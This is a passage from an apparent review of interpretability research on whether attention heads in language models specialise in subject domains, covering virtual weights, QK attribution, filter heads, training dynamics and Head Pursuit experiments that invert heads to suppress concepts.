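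On a multiple-choice question, a query feature for being about to give the answer matched a key feature for the correct answer. Sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers gave pairs of the same form, in which a key feature marked some content as relevant and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce such content. But each task used different features. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. In every task, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position.

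A list of these features would suggest at least three roles. The head, however, reads features only through its query and key weights, which may treat different features alike. Luger and colleagues tested this with what they call virtual weights. They multiplied the direction $d_a$ of the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$, which gives the key that this feature would produce on its own. They did the same for other features and looked for those with the highest cosine similarity after the projection:

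$$\cos\big(d_a W_K,\; d_b W_K\big).$$

For example, let "correct answer" be (1, 0, 0), "fitting sentiment label" (0, 1, 0) and "country name" (0, 0, 1), and let the head have the key matrix

$$W_K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1.8&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The three features are perpendicular in the residual stream, but their keys are (2, 0), (1.8, 0.2) and (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between the first two rises from 0 to 0.99. A query of (1, 0) gives the first two scores of 2 and 1.8, and the third, the country name, a score of 0. This head would attend almost equally to a correct answer and a fitting sentiment label, even if no other part of the model confuses them.

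In the real head, most of the features nearest to "correct answer" marked relevant content in settings other than multiple choice. Before the projection, they had been almost perpendicular to "correct answer". The query side gave the same result. The test does not always find such a broad theme. In the line-width head, the features nearest to a year feature were all about years.

The evidence is that the nearest features share a meaning, which a person has to judge. High similarity alone would prove little because the dictionary has ten million features. If keys had 64 numbers, as in GPT-2, the closest of that many random directions would have a similarity of about 0.6.

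Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and the description "content that the model has marked as relevant" is loose enough to fit almost anything a head might attend to. They would need a more precise description to check every passage for exceptions. Another useful test would be a prompt that contains both a multiple-choice question and a labelled review, since ordinary text may never require the head to distinguish the two. If the query for the answer also attended to the sentiment label, that would show that the head cannot distinguish them.

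### Three standards for one role

Suppose a hypothetical late head deals with food, sport and law. In a recipe it attends to "flour" and promotes "oven", in a match report it attends to "striker" and promotes "goal", and in a court report it attends to "judge" and promotes "appeal". Its key weights map words from all three subjects to nearly the same key, and its OV circuit passes on the subject of whichever word it attends to. In texts about any other subject, it attends to the first token and writes almost nothing.

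One standard is whether people would put the topics under one ordinary heading. By this standard, a head whose topics are food, sport and law has three roles, because no such heading covers them. Kissane and colleagues used this standard when they sorted features by whether they were conceptually related, and Millidge and Black used it to recognise a law head. It is quick to apply, but it depends on the headings that a language provides. Someone who thought of food and sport as "leisure" would count two roles.

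By another standard, a head has one role if it applies the same mechanism to every topic. The imagined head does, so it has one role, and food, sport and law are only its inputs. An induction head has one role for the same reason, whether it completes names or lines of code. However, a mechanism can be described so generally that every head qualifies. For example, "attends to a relevant token and copies information from it" is true of most heads.

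A stricter standard counts a head as having one role if a single short description correctly predicts where it will act and what it will write on new text. Kissane and colleagues tested one SAE feature of a two-layer model in this way. The feature promotes "board" if the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. They wrote a program to find such cases, which accounted for nearly all of the feature's strong activations but not all of its weak ones. In a million tokens, they found only 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. "Board" would have been a bad prediction in those cases, often because the text pointed more strongly to another word.

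Suppose we test the imagined head on 1,000 new passages, 100 on each of ten subjects. The description "acts on any text with a clear subject" is short, but it is right for only 300 passages. "Acts on food, sport and law" is right for all of them, but it lists three separate cases, so the head has three roles. If the head acted on nine of the ten subjects, the short description would be right for 900 passages, and the accurate alternative would be a list of nine. Most people would prefer the short description with one exception, so adding unrelated topics to a head can reduce its number of roles.

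The standards disagree in other ways for similar heads:

| Imagined head | Label | Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, sport and law, with one shared key | Three roles | One role | Three roles |
| Nine of ten subjects, with one shared key | Nine roles | One role | One role, with an exception |
| Lawsuits, prisons and insurance but no other legal topic, with a separate key for each | One role | Three roles | Three roles |

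Prediction is the most useful standard for the dispute about domains because it can prove a label wrong. If "law" correctly describes a head, the head should also act on contracts and patents, even if nobody saw those words in its lists. The same approach could settle whether head 10 in layer 5 is a context head, which would promote words that fit in nearly every new context, or a polysemantic one, which would do so only in a particular dozen contexts.

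### Why training might group topics

Arguments about which topics will share a head are mostly speculative. Related topics may be more likely to share one, partly because the head can match words for both in the same way. "Court" and "defendant" are relevant to both lawsuits and prisons, so one key direction can pick them out for either topic, and earlier layers need to supply only one signal that the text is legal. Food and law would need separate signals, unless some broader property marked the relevant words in both.

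Unrelated topics can also share a key direction, because they seldom appear in the same text and so are rarely confused. This may be why the answer-selection head can map such different features to similar keys.

Counting how often two topics appear in the same document could test these arguments against each other. One would list each head's topics, then compare the counts for pairs from the same head with those for pairs from different heads. Pairs from the same head should appear together more often than other pairs if shared machinery matters more, and less often if avoiding confusion matters more.

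### How heads acquire their jobs

Studies of training provide some indirect evidence. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the heads of a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, captures how precisely training has to set a head's weights. With all other weights fixed, let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

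$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)},$$

which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved. If the loss rises as $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, then $V(t)=2\sqrt t$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Ten independent weights of this kind give 5, and weights with no effect on the loss add nothing. For a real head, researchers can only estimate $\lambda$, by making small random changes to the weights and averaging the rise in loss. Wang and colleagues trust the resulting order of the heads more than the exact values.

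The heads' coefficients were similar at the start of training and then diverged. Grouping the curves by shape reproduced the types of head that the team had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as induction or closing brackets, while heads with high coefficients had memorised many common phrases. The coefficient is therefore roughly like the length of a head's description, so it is relevant to the prediction standard. But it measures how much a head stores, not whether the contents belong together, because a thousand legal phrases could need as many bits as a thousand phrases on mixed subjects.

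To find out what each head had learned, the team replaced its output with its average output and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of the training text. They called head 4 in the second layer a news head because it helps predict "Associated Press", "spokeswoman", date ranges and the word "said" after a quotation. The same head also completes "prevent … from" and "keep … safe", as well as parts of web and email addresses. Some of its other phrases, such as "accused … of", are common in news, but "solve … problems" doesn't fit the label easily. Head 0 in the same layer handles prices and phrases such as "year-ago", but also words from legal or historical writing, such as "defamation".

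These are among the few subject-related heads that a study has also followed through training, and they support the mixed view. Each handles a recognisable group of topics but also does jobs outside it. However, with only 16 heads, the model had much more need to combine jobs than GPT-2 medium does.

Tasks also moved between heads during training. After 8,500 of the 50,000 steps, a head in the first layer predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, a head in the second layer did this, and the original head predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago". Another first-layer head began with word fragments, as in "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and later helped match brackets. The topics in a finished head may therefore be partly what remained after other heads had learned the rest, so there need not be a reason they ended up together.

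The model's two induction heads show a different way a domain can arise. Their coefficients were almost equal on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head did more damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. By the mechanism standard, both heads have the same single role, but one is more important on code.

Later studies of the same small model suggest that the differences between heads are subtle. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, slightly perturbed each head's weights and measured how the loss on individual tokens varied with the overall loss. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation among first-layer heads and 99% among second-layer heads, so the differences that might define roles lie in the remaining 5% and 1%. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language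 Model*, repeated the measurement during training. At step 900 the heads' responses differed little between kinds of token, but by step 9,000 they differed clearly between word beginnings, word endings and other kinds. These categories describe a token's form, so the study could not show whether responses also differed between topics such as law and food.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to Pythia-14M and found hundreds of patterns in prose, mathematics and code. Its examples, such as an exponent of 2 or words that start a sentence, are much narrower than a domain.

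Some evidence also suggests that specialisation does not begin in late layers. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared three layers of Pythia-1.4B during training and found that heads diverged from one another sooner in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24. However, the study measured changes in the attention weights and did not look at topics.

### A theoretical model of specialisation

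Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model simple enough to describe mathematically. Each sequence has one relevant token, which contains a mixture of hidden features, while the other tokens are noise. The model has to find the relevant token and return it. Each head $h$ scores the tokens with a single vector $k_h$, and the model averages the heads' outputs:

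$$\hat y = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell}\operatorname{softmax}_\ell(k_h\cdot x_\ell)\,x_\ell .$$

At first, all the heads learn the average signal and stay alike. They then separate in stages, learning the strongest features before the weaker ones. With standard softmax, each head learns a combination of features instead of specialising in one. For two features with directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, four heads learn the four combinations $\pm e_1 \pm e_2$. If one feature distinguished law from food and the other formal from casual writing, the heads would respond to formal law, casual law, formal food and casual food.

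This mixing happens even though four heads would be enough to give each feature two of its own, so a shortage of heads is not the only possible cause. When Sagitova and colleagues normalised the attention scores across all heads together, instead of separately for each head, the heads tended to follow single features. They found the same contrast with images of handwritten digits, where every standard head mixed several digits and the jointly normalised heads showed distinct ones.

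The model also gives some support to the idea that related topics are learned together. More precisely, the heads learn the directions along which the features' strengths vary most. Suppose two topics, lawsuits and prisons, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 1.8 along the direction in which lawsuits and prisons rise together, but only 0.2 along the direction that contrasts them. The heads should therefore learn "law" first and the difference between lawsuits and prisons much later. Standard softmax could then combine this broad feature with an unrelated one, so the model is compatible with both views of late heads.

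But each head in the model has only one scoring direction and returns tokens unchanged, so, unlike a GPT-2 head, it cannot keep several jobs separate.

In a follow-up, *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) asked how much data specialisation requires. Weaker features needed more training examples. When the penalty on large weights was small, there was also an intermediate range in which the heads differed only because they had fitted random peculiarities of the sample. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that two heads have different roles.

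They also trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes. Heads that connect words by grammar appeared fairly suddenly as the amount of data increased. If domain heads behave the same way, a model may need a certain amount of legal text before it develops a law head, which would fit Ferrando and Voita's guess about heads for single languages. One could test this by training several copies of a model on different amounts of legal text, and checking whether a law head appears and what else it does.

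## Whether such heads look for a domain or only write about it

Most of the evidence for domain heads comes from their OV circuits, which determine what a head writes once it has attended somewhere. Researchers know much less about where these heads attend. Millidge and Black found the word lists for QK circuits much less readable than those for OV circuits, and suspected that attention follows syntax more than meaning. An induction head, for instance, treats every word alike, so the word lists for its QK directions would favour no subject and look meaningless.

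Vocabulary projection may also produce unreadable lists because query and key directions only read from the residual stream and never become output. By a late layer, the stream can contain information such as "this is a court report" in a form that doesn't resemble any word. Unreadable lists therefore don't show that a head's attention is unaffected by the subject of the text.

### Writing legal words by a rule of grammar

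A head could always attend to the most recent noun and have an OV circuit that passes on only a law direction. In a court report the most recent noun is often a word like "judge", so the head writes legal words. In a recipe it attends just as strongly to "flour", which has no component along the law direction, so the head writes almost nothing. Its word lists would all be about law, and removing it would harm predictions on court reports but not on recipes, even though nothing in its QK circuit concerns law.

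*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar possibility, a head that signals that the previous word was an adjective. Position would determine where this head attends, and meaning would determine what it writes. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 whose two circuits use different information. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit matches the vowel sound, and the OV circuit copies the line break.

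Attention patterns on court reports could not distinguish the noun head from a head that attends to legal words, because so many of the nouns there are legal. Recipes would be more informative because they contain no legal words. A head that attends to legal words would probably put most of its attention on the first token, while the noun head would still attend to nouns.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

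A more direct approach is to ask which properties of two words produced the attention score between them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call their method QK attribution. They use SAEs to write the residual vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. The score then expands into one term for each pair of features:

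$$x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}=\sum_{q}\sum_{k} f_q(x_i)\,f_k(x_j)\,\big(d_q\,W_{QK}\,d_k^{\top}\big)+\text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

Here $f_q(x_i)$ is the strength of feature $q$ at the attending position, $f_k(x_j)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the attended position, and $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the features' directions. The number in brackets depends only on the weights.

Suppose the attending position has the features "legal text" with strength 2 and "noun expected" with strength 1. "Judge" has "law word" with strength 3 and "noun" with strength 1, while "flour" has "food word" with strength 3 and "noun" with strength 1. The head's weights are 0.5 for the pair "legal text" and "law word", 2 for the pair "noun expected" and "noun", and 0 for every other pair.

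| Attended word | Legal text with law word | Noun expected with noun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 |
| flour | 0 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the softmax gives "judge" about 95% of the attention. Without the law pair, "judge" and "flour" would get 47% each. This head uses both grammar and subject matter, and the sum shows how much each contributes.

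Some attention heads look for both a specific word and a category of meaning. After a text has mentioned Aunt Mary Sue, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible match "Mary" with the token that followed "Mary" earlier, and independently match features for names of aunts and uncles with each other. Only the second match depends on a category of meaning, since the first would work for any repeated word. The category also affects the answer. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the important heads in a similar text about an Aunt Sally, the model guessed common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

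The terms with constants also matter for domains, because a head with a large term for "constant with law word" would attend to legal words from any text, whereas one with a large term for "legal text with law word" would do so only from legal passages. The heads that Kamath and colleagues studied on multiple-choice questions have terms of both kinds. They always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model is about to give one.

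QK attribution explains attention scores, not the final attention weights. A word with a modest score can get most of the attention if all the others score lower, so a full explanation would also have to cover the words that received little attention. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which adds information that is not in the features.

### An early head that attends within categories

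Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the second of its 12 layers, clearly attends by meaning. From "cat" it attends to "dog" and "horse", from "red" to "blue", and from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It does not attend to other copies of the same word, and if the text contains nothing else from the category, it attends to the first token. Kissane and colleagues had inspected the head and described it only as dealing with successions and pairs.

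The head's scores depend almost entirely on the words themselves. Removing positional information or the output of the first attention layer barely changed them. Researchers could therefore compute the scores between thousands of common words using only the embeddings and the first MLP. The words formed coherent groups.

It is odd that the head avoids copies of the same word, since nothing is more similar to a word than itself. The explanation lies in the symmetric part of the QK matrix, $S=\tfrac12(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^{\top})$, which reproduces the pattern on its own. A word with vector $x$ gets the following score with itself:

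$$x\,S\,x^{\top}=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(x\cdot p_i)^2,$$

where the $p_i$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_i$ are numbers called eigenvalues. Directions with negative eigenvalues lower this score.

In a two-dimensional example, one coordinate gives the category, 2 for colours and −2 for animals, and the other distinguishes words within it. "Red" is (2, 1), "blue" is (2, −1) and "cat" is (−2, 1). With an eigenvalue of 1 for the first coordinate and −1 for the second, "red" scores 5 with "blue", 3 with itself and −5 with "cat". Changing the −1 to 0.5 gives "red" a score of 3.5 with "blue" and 4.5 with itself, so its highest score is now with itself. In the real head, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues were negative. Setting these to zero, or reversing them at half strength, made words attend to themselves more but preserved the grouping by category.

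This head attends to related words, but not in one particular domain. It works for colours, animals, months, numbers, names and verbs, and the word at the attending position determines the category. No other head in GPT-2 small did nearly as well on the same test. That is only weak evidence against late heads that attend to one domain, because the test used shuffled lists of words instead of sentences and penalised attention to repeated words.

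### A places head that avoids places from the same set

In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote, a middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended to the item that didn't belong. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the one country in the list outside Europe. When they listed the words that the head attends from and to most strongly, places dominated both lists, along with some people and teams, which made it look like a specialist in places.

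To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a particular country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Chance would give about 20%.

The QK weights produce this pattern. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key.

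| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

The head therefore reverses a similarity already present in its input, and the foreign city gets the most attention only because the local cities score lower. If the four local cities each score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention that goes to the five.

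These figures do not explain why the head attends to places at all, because subtracting the averages removes whatever the countries' queries have in common, including any general preference for places. The head could look for places in general but attend less to those that belong with the current one.

Another example shows how hard this is to see from the attended words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in a remark about having had a laugh. The strongest pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had moved the Zambian feature there by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation. A researcher who counted only attention to place names would have missed this case, although the head was reading information about a place.

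Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and using "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, reduced it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries probably accounts for only part of the original attention.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Some of the passages where it is most active have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places that are all from the same region, with no odd one out.

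### Summing up the surrounding text

A model can also track the topic of a text without looking for particular words. Six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread their attention over many earlier tokens, and their attention scores depend only weakly on what those tokens are. Their combined output is therefore close to a weighted average of the earlier words. If three of the last ten words each contain 2 units of law and the other seven contain none, an even average contains 0.6 units, regardless of where the three words appear.

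The MLP in the same layer takes this summary as input. About 100 of its 3,072 neurons were especially sensitive to it, and most of these responded to a recognisable feature, such as a topic, language or sentiment. One neuron distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "Labour" raise its activity, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it. Each word adds a little evidence, so no single word needs much attention.

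This result covers only the first layer of a small model, and the neurons separate the topics, not the heads. But if such a summary is available at every position from the first layer on, a late head could pick up the topic wherever it attends, even at the current word. It could then write legal words without looking for any in the text.

### Rules that cover both attending and writing

Friedman and colleagues tried to describe both what a head attends to and what it writes with readable rules. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, then looked for pairs of input features that explain when each output feature is active. In one illustration, the head attends from "speaks" to a Canadian city and promotes "English". Other rules describe suppression. A feature for the ends of web addresses is active at "com" if "://" came earlier, unless the text also contains "twitter",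 which draws the head's attention away.

Some of the rules concern subjects. A feature of head 0 in the first layer is active in passages about cars. It depends on the head attending to words such as "vehicle" and "truck", most strongly from words such as "sober" and "cruise". A feature of head 10 in the same layer tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. Both heads attend slightly more to certain words, even though they are among the six that spread their attention.

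Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict whether 100 randomly chosen features from each head would be active on new passages. The rules worked fairly well in early layers but less well in later ones, where they also needed more terms.

The method partly assumes that heads look for what they write about, because it starts with the input features that most strongly promote an output and only then checks which queries attend to them. Its success in early layers suggests that heads there often do look for what they write about. The poorer fit in later layers could mean that attending and writing depend on different features, but it could equally mean that the rules are more complicated or that the SAEs describe those layers less well.

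### Heads that look for whatever category the prompt names

Experiments with lists give the most direct evidence that heads look for a category. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. Certain heads attended from the last token of the prompt to the fruit. Most of these "filter heads" are in the middle of the model's 80 layers, including one of the main examples, head 19 in layer 35.

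The researchers then copied the queries of 79 such heads into a prompt with a different list and a different target category, such as vehicles. In 86% of cases, the model chose the item that fitted the original request. When they also swapped the keys of that item and an unrelated one, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The query therefore carries the category to look for, and each item's key carries that item's category.

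| What the prompt asks for | Choices that followed the copied query |
|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person with a certain profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a certain country | 58% |
| A person of a certain nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes | 4% |

The team chose the heads using only objects, so the results for professions and countries show that the same heads look for different categories. The heads respond to meaning but are not tied to one domain, because the prompt determines which category they look for.

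When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. In that case, the model seems to mark the matching item as it reads the list and retrieve it later. A late head could do something similar in a court report, attending to words that earlier layers have marked as important, whether or not they are legal terms.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the directions that filter heads use in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. For each category, they averaged the products of queries and keys over items that match the request, and subtracted the average over items that do not:

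$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

The SVD of this matrix gives the query and key directions for the category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one pair of directions, but this is less informative than it sounds because the prompts could produce the same result in any head. If every prompt asks for fruit, the query hardly changes, so $\Delta C$ is close to the product of one query and one average difference between keys, which has rank one.

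Lee and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They swapped the parts of two items' keys that lie along the five category directions, for instance between a fruit and an animal. This moved some of the attention from one item to the other, much more than swapping parts along random directions did. The rest of the attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use other information. In a plot of 13 categories, the keys for food, liquids and fruit lay near one another, as did those for countries, states and cities. Broad domains could therefore exist as neighbouring regions in what a head looks for.

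### Evidence on law and code

An analysis of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) used SAE features to examine the weights of head 7 in layer 13, halfway through the network. A feature for legal terms and court proceedings had a positive score with itself (+0.32), as did features for structured data in programs (+0.32) and restaurant reviews (+0.25). Both pairings of the legal and programming features had negative scores (−0.33 and −0.32).

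These scores are consistent with a head that attends to words on the current subject, whatever it is. But the law and programming features may point in nearly opposite directions in the residual stream. If so, any head that attends from the legal feature to itself would have four scores of about equal size with this pattern of signs. The analysis also ignored position and relied on automatic feature labels, many of which were poor.

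Where a head attends can depend on whether the text is code. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 25 in layer 16 of the 32-layer Llama 2-7B is active on code from GitHub but puts most of its attention on the first token in Wikipedia articles.

A toy model from Guo and colleagues suggests that such a head need not detect code as a subject. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences of characters in which three common characters act as triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger. The head learned to attend to the previous position at a trigger and to the first token everywhere else. In the same way, a real head whose triggers were common in code and rare in encyclopaedia articles would be active on code.

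Whether a head counts as inactive also depends on how researchers measure it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that Guo and colleagues measured only attention weights, and proposes measures that include the size of a head's output. On a recipe, the imagined noun head would seem active by its attention weights, because it keeps attending to nouns, but inactive by the size of its output.

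None of the heads measured in these experiments on lists, law and code is clearly a late head devoted to one domain. One could test a suspected late law head on texts where legal and other words appear in the same grammatical positions, such as reports of a lawsuit against a bakery. If the head looks for legal words, it should attend more to "judge" than to "baker" from the same query position, and swapping the legal features between the two words' keys should shift attention to "baker".

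## What happens to the output when domain heads are changed

If a late head specialises in law, changing it should change what the model writes about law and leave most other text alone. *Head Pursuit*, by Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, tests this most thoroughly. It selects heads by subject and then reverses or amplifies their output. The experiments used Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and several models that also take images as input.

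### Scoring heads against a list of words

Vocabulary projection is applied to one vector at a time, and its highest-scoring tokens are often near-synonyms. *Head Pursuit* instead uses simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that approximates many vectors at once with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. The dictionary is the unembedding matrix, so each entry is the output vector $D_j$ of one token. The vectors to approximate are the rows of a table $H$. Each row is a head's output on one prompt, averaged over the prompt's tokens.

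The algorithm keeps a remainder $R$, the part of $H$ that it has not yet explained. At the start this is all of $H$. In each round it finds the token that best matches the remainder across all $n$ prompts,

$$p=\arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert D_j\cdot R_i\rvert ,$$

adds that token to the selected set $S$, and recalculates how much of each selected token every prompt needs:

$$W=\arg\min_{W}\lVert H-W D_S\rVert .$$

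The new remainder is $R=H-WD_S$, and the next round begins.

Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "red", (0.8, 0.6) for "scarlet" and (0, 1) for "blue", and a head writes (4, 1) on one prompt and (2, −1) on another. Vocabulary projection ranks "red" first and "scarlet" second on both prompts. Matching pursuit adds up each token's absolute scores across the prompts, and it also picks "red" first, with a total of 6. Subtracting the "red" component leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Blue" now totals 2 and "scarlet" only 1.2, so matching pursuit picks "blue" second. One round of matching pursuit on a single prompt is nearly the same as vocabulary projection, except that it can also pick tokens whose scores the head lowers, because it uses absolute values.

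Basile and colleagues ran the algorithm on Mistral's heads with questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz dataset. For comparison, they listed the tokens that most often ranked first under plain projection.

| Head | Their label | First five tokens from matching pursuit | Most frequent tokens from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
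| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American (twice), Americans, America, California |
| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, 9 and single letters |

These lists are less open to the objection that related words have similar output vectors. Once the algorithm has fitted "December", "July" can enter the list only through the part of its vector that differs from the vector for "December". The labels still involve judgement. "Politics" is the only label as broad as law or food, its head is just past the middle of the network, and its first token is "COVID". Someone who saw only the projected tokens would probably have called it a pandemic head.

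To score heads for a chosen concept, the researchers keep only the dictionary entries for a list of keywords, run the algorithm (typically for 50 rounds), and calculate the share of the variation in the head's output that the keywords explain. In the example above, the squared lengths of the two outputs add up to 22, and "red" accounts for 20 of that, or 91%.

Ranking heads by this kind of share puts the most specialised ones first. A head with a small output that is entirely about countries ranks above one with a large output split equally between countries and something else. The experiments therefore test the most specialised heads in the model, and their success would not show that most heads are specialised.

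### Country names and toxic language

In the first experiment, Basile and colleagues ranked Mistral's heads by how well country names explained their output on training questions. They then multiplied the output of the top heads by −1 while the model answered new questions, and just over 6% of its answers were countries. As a control, they inverted ten random sets of other heads, with the same number from each layer.

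Inverting eight heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced the score on questions about countries, and inverting more reduced it further. The score on other questions also fell, but more gradually, while inverting random heads had little effect on either score. The researchers expected some decline on other questions because the subjects overlap. For example, a question about a city or a king may well depend on knowing the country. But the same decline would occur if the heads also did unrelated work, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

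The more informative comparison is with heads chosen by vocabulary projection, based on their average score for country names. Inverting these heads harmed both kinds of answer equally. They clearly matter for answering questions, so disturbing important heads is not enough to produce the selective effect seen with the other set.

The second experiment concerned toxic language, which is more a style than a subject. Another model, Llama 3.1, picked out the offensive words in Mistral's responses to two sets of provocative prompts, and these words were the keywords for choosing heads. After the heads were inverted, a separate classifier counted the toxic responses. The table shows these counts relative to the unaltered model's count, which is set to 1.

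| Prompts | How the heads were chosen | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Matching pursuit | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | Projection | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| | Random | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | Matching pursuit | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| | Projection | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| | Random | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The advantage over projection is small at eight heads and clearest at 32 heads on the second set of prompts. When 16 or 32 heads were changed, offensive words that had not been used to select the heads also became rarer, which suggests that the heads cover a broader area than the keyword list. Both measures count only toxicity, so they cannot be used to tell whether the text became less sensible.

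### Classifying and describing pictures

LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a version of Mistral that other researchers fine-tuned to answer questions about images. Basile and colleagues used the class names of six image datasets as keywords and inverted the top heads. They then counted how often the model still gave exactly the right class name. The figures are shares of the model's normal accuracy.

| Images | 8 chosen heads | 16 chosen heads | 32 chosen heads | 32 heads chosen by projection | 32 random heads |
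|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Textures (DTD) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Changing eight heads was enough to destroy the model's performance on traffic signs but had no effect on textures, probably because more heads have similar functions for textures.

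The two digit datasets also had many of their top 16 heads in common, as did the two datasets of images taken from above. Inverting the heads chosen for one dataset did more damage to a related dataset than to an unrelated one. The method itself produces part of this overlap, because both digit datasets have the same ten class names and so the same keywords. But inverting the heads chosen for digits also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Shared keywords are a weaker explanation here, and the pictures look quite different, so this is fairly good evidence that some heads deal with numbers in general.

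In the last experiment, LLaVA captioned photographs while the researchers tried to suppress or promote words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They multiplied the selected heads' output by −1 to suppress a concept and by 5 to promote it. They measured caption quality by comparing the captions with human-written ones.

| Words | Frequency when suppressed (8, 16, 32 heads) | Caption quality (32 heads) | Frequency when promoted (8, 16, 32 heads) | Caption quality (32 heads) |
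|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.27, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.53, 1.39, 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 0.10, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.13, 4.97, 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantities | 0.84, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.16, 1.50, 1.61 | 0.90 |

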